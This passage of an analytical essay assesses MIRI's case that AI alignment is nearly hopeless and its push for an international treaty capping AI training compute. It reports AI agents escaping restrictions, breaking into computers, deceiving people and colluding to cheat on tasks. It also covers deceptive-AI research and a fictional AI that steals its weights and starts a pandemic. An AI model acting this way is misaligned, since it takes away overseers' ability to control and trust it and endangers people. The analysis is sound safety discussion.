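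Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, disputed Dai's description of the plan. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and their strategy had seemed to be making technical progress on alignment, building a public intellectual field around it, and improving the judgment of the people who would make the key decisions. On this account, MIRI's writing about pivotal acts was advice for whoever ended up with a powerful AI. Another commenter, who had taken part in discussions of pivotal acts at MIRI, remembered that the staff thought one would require an AGI, and said it was unclear how large a part they meant to play themselves. Dai toned down the post, which had originally referred to taking over the world. Habryka conceded that there had been a real debate, and that people had argued explicitly against alternatives such as raising human intelligence,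 which Habryka now thinks are much better bets.

Dai's strongest evidence concerns that alternative. Years earlier, Dai had proposed creating many more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection and trying to delay AI until they grew up. Another member of the community was working on a similar proposal, which seemed to be gaining support but then faded. Dai would be surprised if Yudkowsky's optimism about building a safe AI had nothing to do with that, but admits to having no direct evidence. A mild form of the charge is therefore plausible. Many people in a small field deferred to Yudkowsky and adopted his ranking of the options along with his arguments about the danger, so MIRI didn't have to suppress anyone.

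Someone asked what coordinating a pause could have meant before there was a race to stop. Dai mostly described ways to prepare. MIRI could have said openly that alignment research might fail and that the world might then need to pause. It could have studied social movements, discouraged anyone from planning to build a world-changing AI without broad consent, and gathered people, money and connections. Once prepared, it could have sought an early ban or waited for an arms race and opposed it then. The questioner thought that some of this had happened, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter on AI safety from 2015. But if Dai is right about the rest, MIRI's earlier judgement delayed the campaign by about ten years, which accounts for part of the treaty's present difficulty.

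### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace's essay came out on December 22, 2022, three months before Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Grace complained about the different standards of ambition and also tried to show that restraint in technology is common. One example was a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Others were nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries with very different cultures have also barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and no treaty forbids it. Yudkowsky had used the same case in 2021 to argue that public fear can't be steered.

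The examples show that people can slow a valuable technology. They don't show that the halt MIRI wants would work, because nearly all of the restrictions were violated. Grace mentions that someone in China went to prison for using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies. The world could tolerate that violation, but in Yudkowsky's view it could not survive even one superintelligence, so an AI ban only as effective as the one on editing babies would fail.

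Grace also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race, using a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds when the other doesn't takes all of the other's property, worth ten units. In a second version, building by either player destroys everything both of them own. In a third, building destroys everything half the time. The table shows what one player gains or loses.

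| Version of the game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always destroys everything | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building destroys everything half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player's best choice is to build, whatever the rival does, but if building always means destruction, the best choice is always to hold back. In the third version of the game, the best choice is to copy the rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

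The turning points follow from the same payoffs. A player whose rival is holding back should also hold back once the chance of destruction passes 45%, or 90% if the rival is already building. Yudkowsky's estimate is higher than both, so anyone he fully convinced would have no reason to race. This makes persuasion far more useful than it looked in 2021, when he treated the builders' enthusiasm as fixed.

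But partial persuasion may not be enough. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at between 5 and 10%. At those odds, a player in this game should build in every case. Grace warns that the payoffs are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building an AI. A larger loss lowers the turning points, but only for players who count extinction as their own loss and don't expect the rival to cause it anyway.

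Finally, Grace thought that convincing people "doesn't seem that hard." The evidence was informal conversations about the danger with many Uber drivers, a makeup artist and a therapist. Grace couldn't remember ever having trouble. Byrnes had predicted the opposite in a passage that Grace quotes. Byrnes argued that regulation would fail because everyone likes research that cures diseases and creates jobs, and that the attempt would turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety. Nobody could settle this by reasoning about it, but a few conversations or an opinion poll would have been an easy way to start. MIRI had kept its outreach mainly to technical audiences, so it had little evidence about how everyone else would react.

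### What changed in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too short, because making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years. He proposed an indefinite moratorium with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power allowed for training, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. He argued that member states should be willing to destroy a cluster by airstrike if a country outside the agreement built one, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

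These demands closely follow the exceptions he had made when he ruled out a halt. In 2021 he thought major governments were helpless unless they would start nuclear wars over AI. In 2022 he thought joint restraint would only buy time unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. The article asks governments to do nearly all of this, though the falling cap would offset software progress, not stop it. His view of what a halt would require had therefore hardly changed, but he was now willing to ask for it.

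The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky the day after the article came out and asked what the point was, since governments probably wouldn't adopt such a treaty. Yudkowsky said that he too had thought it very unlikely, but friends kept telling him that when people outside the tech industry heard about the danger, they thought maybe nobody should build AGI. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." It seemed foolish to him not even to try. Patel asked whether anyone in government had contacted him and seemed to broadly understand the problem. Yudkowsky said no, and he still expected everyone to die.

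The admission is candid, and it shows how little evidence Yudkowsky had for his earlier judgement. He had ruled out a halt partly because of an assumption about public opinion that he hadn't checked, and he began to drop that assumption because of secondhand reports. Those reports were enough to justify writing an article, which takes little effort, but they weren't much evidence about what governments would do.

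Patel wondered whether Yudkowsky should have waited until a more advanced system, such as a future GPT-6, had frightened people. Yudkowsky didn't trust himself to time public opinion that precisely. He also thought delay would make a halt harder, because companies would by then have built AI into everything. Algorithms would keep improving even under a fixed limit on computing power, so a halt that started from a more capable system would leave a smaller margin of safety.

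In the same interview, he answered his second objection, that a delay led nowhere. He did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, but he hoped that people would use the time for human cognitive enhancement, which he called one of several "Hail Mary passes." Nothing that happened in 2023 had made enhancement more promising, and Dai had suggested much the same plan years before, so on this point MIRI had changed its mind about an old argument. Byrnes still objects that extra geniuses would speed up dangerous AI research as well as alignment.

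In the January 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in some solution that relied on an aligned AI, because the difficulties of an international agreement had looked so obvious. Bourgon attributed the change to MIRI's falling hope in technical work and the moderate success of its communications.

MIRI's loss of hope in technical work is evidence only about alignment. It can make a treaty rank higher among MIRI's options without making one any more likely. The dates also suggest that this loss of hope wasn't enough by itself to change MIRI's mind, since MIRI had been deeply pessimistic about alignment for more than two years before it turned to governments. In December 2020 Soares declared MIRI's main research push largely a failure, but in mid-2022 Bensinger still wrote, in a comment on Yudkowsky's document, that trying to solve alignment directly was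 the most useful thing the world could be doing.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. Bourgon presented this as a reason for pessimism, because it suggested that a deadly AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that fall, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. But a shorter deadline hurts both alignment research and a treaty, since diplomacy can be as slow as mathematics. Millions of people were also now talking to a clever AI that had not killed anyone, and this did favor a treaty, though Bourgon didn't list it under this heading. It was the period of public debate that the second assumption had ruled out, and it justified a large revision because it contradicted a specific expectation.

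The reception of the TIME article is evidence about public opinion. The article was the most-read page on the magazine's site for a week, and a reporter asked about the issue at a White House press briefing. Bourgon wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected, and that their responses were "pretty reasonable." This would have surprised someone who had assumed no support at all. It is weaker evidence of how many readers agreed, or whether they would still agree if a halt meant giving something up.

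Bourgon also cited the public warnings from Hinton and Bengio and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. These show that concern had become respectable among experts, which matters because politicians ask experts for advice. But they are weak evidence for a treaty, because the statement doesn't mention a halt and its signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who went on building more powerful systems. In terms of Grace's game, those executives may have thought the danger was serious but too small to make them stop.

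The last piece of evidence involved government most directly. In 2023, Bourgon took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking participants for their "p(doom)," slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. MIRI would not have predicted that at the start of the year. But the senators did not commit to anything by listening, and the forum involved only one country's legislature, while a treaty would also need China.

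None of these reasons is evidence that governments could agree on a halt, verify it or keep to it for decades. In 2022 Yudkowsky had told optimists to win an easier ban first, and Bourgon mentioned no such win. By that standard, MIRI changed course before the test had produced a result. MIRI could reply that waiting was too dangerous. That is a fair reason to start a campaign, but it doesn't make the campaign more likely to work.

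MIRI may have needed only a modest change in its estimates to turn to a treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2022 someone saw a 1% chance that the major governments would ever want a treaty, and that a reception as warm as the one in 2023 was three times as likely if they someday would as if they never would. The 1% should then rise to about 3%. The treaty would still probably fail, but it would look more promising than alignment if hopes for alignment had meanwhile dropped to 2%. Bourgon's wording fits a change of about this size: policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us," but every other plan MIRI knew of looked even worse.

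MIRI's account barely explains how a halt could work when AI hardware is so widely available. In 2022 that availability was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026, he argues that only coordinated international law can remove the danger, and calls for a global treaty restricting the specialized hardware that trains and runs the most advanced AI. The two positions are compatible if governments can still bring the chips under control, as he already proposed in TIME. But all the encouraging news that Bourgon listed was about what people had said, which doesn't show whether governments could track and inspect the chips.

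## The argument that alignment is nearly hopeless

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI defends that figure in *The Problem* with claims that mostly also appear in the book and in Yudkowsky's 2022 list. It argues that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, that training doesn't settle what a system will want, and that a superintelligence that wants the wrong things would kill everyone. It also argues that methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, that nobody will get to correct the first failure, and that there is too little time.

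If all six claims have to be true, each one has to be very likely. Someone who thought each was 90% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all six at only 53%. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim would have to be more than 98% likely. MIRI answers that many paths seem to lead to catastrophe, so its conclusion could hold even if one of the claims is false. That is plausible for only some of the claims.

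### What MIRI means by hopeless

Yudkowsky called *AGI Ruin* a "poorly organized list of individual rants." He had given up on finding a better order because readers have different reasons for hope and each wants their own answered first. *AGI Ruin* is therefore more a collection of reasons why particular plans would fail than a single proof.

The version on MIRI's website denies that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to a change in how engineers build neural networks. Most networks once passed signals between layers using a complicated function called a sigmoid, which worked badly when there were many layers. Its replacement, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative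 ones into zero. ReLU is much simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the first superintelligence to arrive before researchers have found the equivalent ideas for alignment.

*The Problem* takes the same position. MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle, but says that finding them could take several generations of researchers. So it claims that present methods cannot solve alignment in time, which is a weaker claim than that alignment is unsolvable.

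Some entries in the list sound stronger. Yudkowsky describes two approaches and rejects both. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to correct it. He thinks human values are too complicated for anyone to get this right on the first try. The other is to build a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction. He calls this "lethally unworkable" because accepting correction conflicts with the reasoning that makes an AI capable. He compares it to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and training it to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. His evidence includes MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about. A small team's failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that nobody could solve it, and the story about the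 textbook assumes that somebody eventually would.

MIRI's version of the list sets a very low bar for success, though critics sometimes accuse MIRI of demanding perfection. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could do some task that ended the danger from other AIs. If anyone survives, he counts alignment as solved. He also thinks that anyone who could bring the risk below near-certain extinction could get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. On this view, extinction is either almost certain or fairly unlikely, depending on whether people understand what they are doing. This helps explain why MIRI's estimates are so much more extreme than other people's.

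The difficulty is knowing beforehand that an AI meets the bar. Yudkowsky asks for "justifiable cause to believe" that it won't kill everyone, and most of the dispute is about what could justify that belief.

### Systems that nobody designed

The least controversial premise is that engineers grow AI systems. The evidence for it is testimony from people who study neural networks, including some who work for the AI companies. MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work." Neel Nanda, who led a team at Google DeepMind working on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside these networks, said it was absurd to conclude from the progress made that the problem was under control. The premise is also easy to test, because anyone who could reliably read a system's goals from its billions of numbers would refute it.

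But such a breakthrough would not change MIRI's conclusion much. In the list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky argues that if people discovered that a moderately capable AI was planning to kill everyone, they would still not know how to build a more capable one that wasn't. Using the discovery in training could even backfire. Penalizing an AI whenever a detector finds a dangerous thought partly reduces such thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. The book accepts that AI could help with interpretability research but, as Kraus reports, argues that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it. That is a fair point, although with a reliable detector, careful developers would at least know when to stop.

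In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, Collier questions what this premise contributes. The book treats the fact that AIs are grown as a reason to expect strange values. Yet Yudkowsky also expected strange values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. He argued then that an AI would rapidly improve itself and that its values would change drastically in the process. If that argument is right, how people built the original system hardly matters. Collier adds that growing an AI from human writing might even help, because the writing carries human values and ways of thinking.

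Yudkowsky and Soares could answer, as Collier expects them to, that the dangers of superintelligence don't depend on any particular design. There is nothing wrong with having two arguments for one conclusion, but it is worrying that the conclusion stayed the same while the technology changed almost completely. This suggests that facts about the technology had little influence on it. Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares cite facts about current systems when these support their thesis and otherwise retreat to abstract reasoning. If people can't learn anything about superintelligence by studying current AIs, then the misbehavior of current AIs isn't evidence about it either.

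### What training leaves undecided

*The Problem* splits the task of giving an AI the right goals into two parts. *Outer alignment* means choosing the right goal, and the danger is that an AI pursues a badly chosen one to extremes. *Inner alignment* means getting any chosen goal into the AI at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because developers can observe and reward only what a system does, and two systems with different goals can behave identically in training.

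When MIRI wrote the text, the most important method of steering AI was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The ratings contain predictable mistakes, so a model can learn to flatter the raters. The method also stops working when the model's plans become too complicated for people to judge. MIRI compares the method to using a whip to train a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns to associate certain actions with the whip, but it does not come to care whether the keeper lives.

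MIRI's main evidence that training leads to the wrong goals is human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky gives this example great weight because it is the only known case of an optimizing process that produced general intelligence. But a single case can show only that such a thing is possible, not that it will happen almost every time. Kraus points out that no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to check its progress or added clever tests, and that AI companies also have to sell useful products and obey laws. MIRI acknowledges that training is much less random than evolution, but says that both find simple solutions that are just good enough and build on them. Whether an engineer's supervision makes up for this depends on whether the engineer can tell what an AI wants, so the argument again depends on how little anyone can see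 inside an AI.

Chatbot behavior offers some support to both sides. The book cites "Sydney," a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile after it failed to break up Roose's marriage. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly an alien motive and that developers have largely fixed the problem. In September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was almost never openly hostile to them. It is also easy to understand why chatbots sometimes flatter people into dependency or psychosis, since flattery keeps customers coming back. MIRI regards such fixes as changes to surface behavior. Collier accepts that they may not work on much more capable systems, but objects that the book never mentions them. The fixes are good evidence that developers can shape how a weak system usually behaves, but they provide little evidence about a system that could gain something by behaving differently.

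AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, provided a more serious test in 2026. As Yudkowsky and colleagues recount, agents began to escape their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July some were breaking into other companies' computers. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents deceived people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and obtain resources. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that what had happened was much worse than the first announcements implied.

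These incidents are evidence against the view that ordinary training already keeps capable agents within their instructions. They also fit MIRI's prediction that agents with almost any goal would seek resources and internet access. But cheating on a task to get a better score is a fairly familiar fault of training, and it doesn't require the bizarre goals that the book describes. In *P(doom)*, a response to that month's alarm about extinction, the software engineer Ronacher (2026) concludes more modestly that people can still turn these systems off once they find them. Ronacher doesn't think agents are anywhere near copying themselves onto other computers to survive, but is bothered that OpenAI and Anthropic operate at such a scale that they can apparently fail to notice what their own systems are doing.

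### Why the wrong goals would be fatal

In *The Problem*, MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence with almost any goal would wipe out humanity, even without malice. It could use the matter and energy that keep people alive. It would have a reason to remove them as competitors, if only because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. And even if it ignored them, its factories could multiply so fast that their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

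One common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over. People did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. According to Collier, the book also considers whether an AI might find humans useful, keep them as pets or not care enough to kill them. Collier finds some of the book's answers good, but notes that people were already giving all of them in 2008.

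MIRI's argument that a superintelligence would win starts from a minimum estimate of its abilities, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. In one week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI admits that experiments would limit this speedup, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. It expects them to run fewer tests and plan each one carefully, as designers of space probes do, and to prefer tiny machines or microbes that multiply quickly. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and pays someone to mix the proteins that come back, producing microscopic factories. In the book, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the system), starts a pandemic and then improves itself into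 a superintelligence.

Kraus thinks this story shows how many chances people would have to stop such an AI. Developers could protect the weights better, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a powerful one writes. Inventing microscopic factories might also be hard for an AI only moderately smarter than people. By then there could be billions of other capable AIs, and some of them might help defend humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on humanity's side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this. This part of the dispute therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is.

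MIRI's argument relies on an unusual standard of proof. It claims that at least one of the many things a superintelligence could do would defeat humanity, without claiming to know which, just as someone can be sure of losing to a chess program without predicting its moves. This is persuasive for an AI that is far better than people at everything, but much less so for the first AI that is somewhat better, which developers will have to deal with first. Collier reports wide agreement among people who work on AI safety that a superintelligence could take over the world and would be inclined to, with more disagreement about whether everyone would die.

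### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to the need to succeed on the "first critical try." Engineers normally make unfamiliar technology work by failing, finding out why and trying again. The book compares aligning a superintelligence to three fields where that process is difficult. Faults in a space probe may appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can get out of control faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker who looks for the rare case that nobody considered. Kraus objects that analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The book's online supplement concedes that some comparisons make alignment look easier, then lists ways AI could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons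 developed from other deadly explosives, whereas AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

The most important objection concerns how quickly AI will improve. Collier says the argument needs a *fast takeoff*, a sharp jump from AI below the human level to AI far above it. The book mentions this idea in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. If progress is continuous, even if quick, people should get more than one chance to learn. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and Collier notes that they have spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

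He is right that a first critical try will come however slowly AI improves. At some point a system will for the first time be able to defeat humanity, and people cannot recover if it tries and succeeds. But it matters a great deal how different that system is from the ones developers have already tested. If it is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, most of what they have learned may still apply. In the comments on *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a LessWrong user compares this to taking a machine built in America to Australia, where it usually works even though it has never run there before.

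MIRI's best answer is that an AI's situation can change abruptly even if its abilities don't. An AI that would like to take over but can't has good reason to behave well, so its behavior reveals what it wants only once it can succeed. In *The Problem*, MIRI compares judging an AI by its earlier behavior to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

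An example with invented numbers shows when this answer works. Suppose developers think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or only pretending to be, and an aligned AI always passes their tests. If a pretending AI passes 99% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the AI is aligned from 50% to just over 50%. If pretending is difficult and such an AI passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 83%. Tests are therefore informative while AIs are bad at deception, but almost useless once AIs are good at it.

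AIs have begun to deceive people, though they are still bad at it. *The Problem* cites research by Anthropic from January 2024 in which an AI hid instructions from the people evaluating it and reasoned poorly about when to lie. MIRI takes this as an early sign of something much worse. The result could also encourage people who expect gradual progress, since researchers produced the problem in a system weak enough to study. The experiment doesn't show how often AIs would develop secret aims on their own, because the researchers had given the AI those instructions.

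Yudkowsky thought that deliberately producing future problems early would help only if researchers could predict all the problems that matter, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on far more capable systems. He guessed that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would appear only after deception did. He based this on the assumption, made for lack of other information, that deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems. Because the estimate doesn't come from counting actual problems, it gives little support to a confident forecast.

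The speed of progress matters even to people who accept much of the rest of MIRI's argument. A LessWrong commenter on MIRI's text thought that three years with AIs near the human level would make a takeover about three times less likely. That would reduce a 90% risk to 30%, which is still terrible but no longer nearly hopeless. Kraus can't see why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too dangerous to control. MIRI has shown that good behavior in tests can be misleading, but its 90% figure depends on something close to everything learned from weaker systems failing at once, which it hasn't shown.

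### Too little time, and whether AI can supply more

Yudkowsky thinks that people face both a short deadline and mistakes that are hard to correct, and that either alone would be a grave threat by historical standards. With a century to work, researchers would have time to discover better methods despite such mistakes, and unlimited safe retries would help them even on a short deadline.

Recent forecasts strengthen the premise that time is short. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters and the general public had expected much less progress than occurred. AI researchers had also expected too little, and only company leaders had mostly expected slightly too much. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that on the current path, an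 AI able to do the work of an AI company's researchers would appear in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and considers full superintelligence that year possible but not the most likely outcome. But Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to turn out well.

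Whether there is enough time also depends on how long alignment will take, which these forecasts don't cover. MIRI's estimate of several generations is a judgement based on its experience of the field. AI could make that estimate obsolete by speeding up alignment research. If it made the research 25 times faster, to take an invented figure, fifty years of work would take two. Kraus calls this possible speedup perhaps the most important reason for optimism.

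Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover how to align a superintelligence would itself be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. They add that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. In *The Problem*, MIRI sees the same difficulty in judging solutions for a well-funded crash program of human researchers. Its organizers would have to find the few people able to recognize a solution that won't kill everyone, among many others with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that spending a billion dollars on the field would produce mostly noise. He was claiming that more effort would barely help, not only that success was unlikely.

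OpenAI's record partly supports MIRI's distrust. In July 2023 the company set up a team to align superintelligence and said that its existing techniques would not work on such a system. It disbanded the team ten months later, after several resignations, and the team's former leader Jan Leike accused it of cutting corners on safety. This is good evidence about how one company treated the problem, but it doesn't show that better-supported researchers would fail. The claim that the field can't recognize progress is also hard to test from outside, because anyone who points to progress can be told it isn't the real kind. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future AIs will be capable enough to produce useful ideas and safe enough not to murder anyone.

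### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who rejected some of MIRI's assumptions in the 2010s, has since become much more alarmed. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AIs would make the decisions on Earth and people could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

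A few days later, Christiano gave more figures in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), speaking for himself and not for the board. He put the risk of a takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Without such precautions, he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply that a superintelligence developed that year without those precautions would have a well over 30% chance of taking control before the year ended.

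His reasons mostly concern speed and security. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also said that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft. This supports MIRI's view that time is short and the companies are careless, but it is an expert's forecast, not a test of whether alignment methods fail on a superintelligence.

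He is pessimistic about each current method of alignment but doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Better grading of AI systems' work, and fixes for the tricks they use to score well without doing a task, should help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AIs will find the solution as they improve. MIRI considers that plan unsound. But if three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 78%. Real approaches probably share weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower. Even a single approach with a 40% chance would be far better than MIRI expects, and would come close to the bar that Yudkowsky set in 2022.

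Other worried researchers also give lower numbers than MIRI. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates describe different outcomes and periods. Some also allow for the possibility that people might slow AI down, whereas MIRI's 90% assumes no aggressive response from governments. Part of the gap would disappear if everyone answered the same question. The rest comes mainly from the disagreement about whether people can learn enough from weaker systems, and with their help, before the first attempt that has to succeed.

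### What the argument demands of a plan

MIRI's objections to alignment research amount to eight demands, which apply to any plan for surviving superintelligence.

1. The plan has to work on the first attempt that matters, because nobody can correct a failure that kills everyone.
2. It has to be ready before any developer can build a superintelligence, including the least careful one.
3. It has to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. A project that behaves responsibly only delays the disaster if its rivals carry on.
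4. It has to keep working as AI improves, including through sudden gains that defeat several safeguards at once.
5. It has to withstand intelligent opponents who search for gaps and hide what they are doing.
6. Its supporters need evidence that it will work under real conditions. Success in easier conditions counts only if there is a good reason to think that it will carry over.
7. The people in charge have to be able to tell a sound proposal from one that merely looks good, and to reject every proposal if none is sound, despite pressure to approve one.
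8. It doesn't have to be perfect. A substantial chance that people survive is enough, provided that the estimate is well founded.

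## The argument that a treaty is achievable

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make it illegal to own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 unless inspectors can monitor them. The rule would hardly affect ordinary computer owners, because these chips, Nvidia's H100s, normally run in companies' data centers, and nine of them would cost at least $270,000, according to *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page of their book's online supplement. Nobody knows how many chips it takes to build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather set the limit too low, which would delay a few people's projects, than too high, which they think would kill everyone. They also want to ban AI research, because new insights could let people get around the monitoring.

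The supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters offer it only as an illustration, since they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It contains fifteen articles and explains which existing treaties and laws each one resembles.

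### What the agreement would ban

The United States and China would lead the agreement because their companies lead the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore try to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI chips, and by imposing sanctions where necessary.

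An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would make the main decisions unanimously. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how people use them and keep the rules up to date. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make joining difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

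The central rules limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers may use to train a model.

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| New model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

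These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times what the agreement would allow. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

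Much of today's AI would stay legal under the treaty. People could still use existing models, including ChatGPT and models that anyone can download. Companies could keep their chips and buy new ones, as long as they put larger clusters in monitored facilities. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars could continue, and the technical body could exempt particular projects from the limits. People would mainly give up the next generation of general-purpose models.

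### One training run

Suppose a university lab wants to train a language model with 1.2 × 10²² operations, just above the threshold for monitoring. It has 32 H100s, which could finish the training in four to five days. The agreement covers any cluster larger than 16 H100s, so the lab has already had to put its chips in a declared facility.

Before training starts, the lab has to give the technical body all of the training code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, with safeguards against copying. They also approve in advance any small changes the lab may want to make during training. Inspectors from both the United States and China then have to visit the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. If one of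 the lab's students has invented a better way to train models, the lab can't use it, and the invention could be evidence of illegal research.

While the model trains, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished version and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. Officials can then test the finished model. If it is more capable than expected, they can lower the thresholds for everyone, unless the US or China objects. The lab's 32 chips would need about a year to reach the upper threshold, so it would struggle to continue past it secretly.

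An American lab would therefore need a Chinese official's permission for a five-day experiment, and a Chinese lab would need an American official's. Each government would have first-hand evidence that the other was complying with the treaty. But either could also hold the other back by refusing harmless projects, and the arrangement would require a great many inspectors.

### Finding and watching the chips

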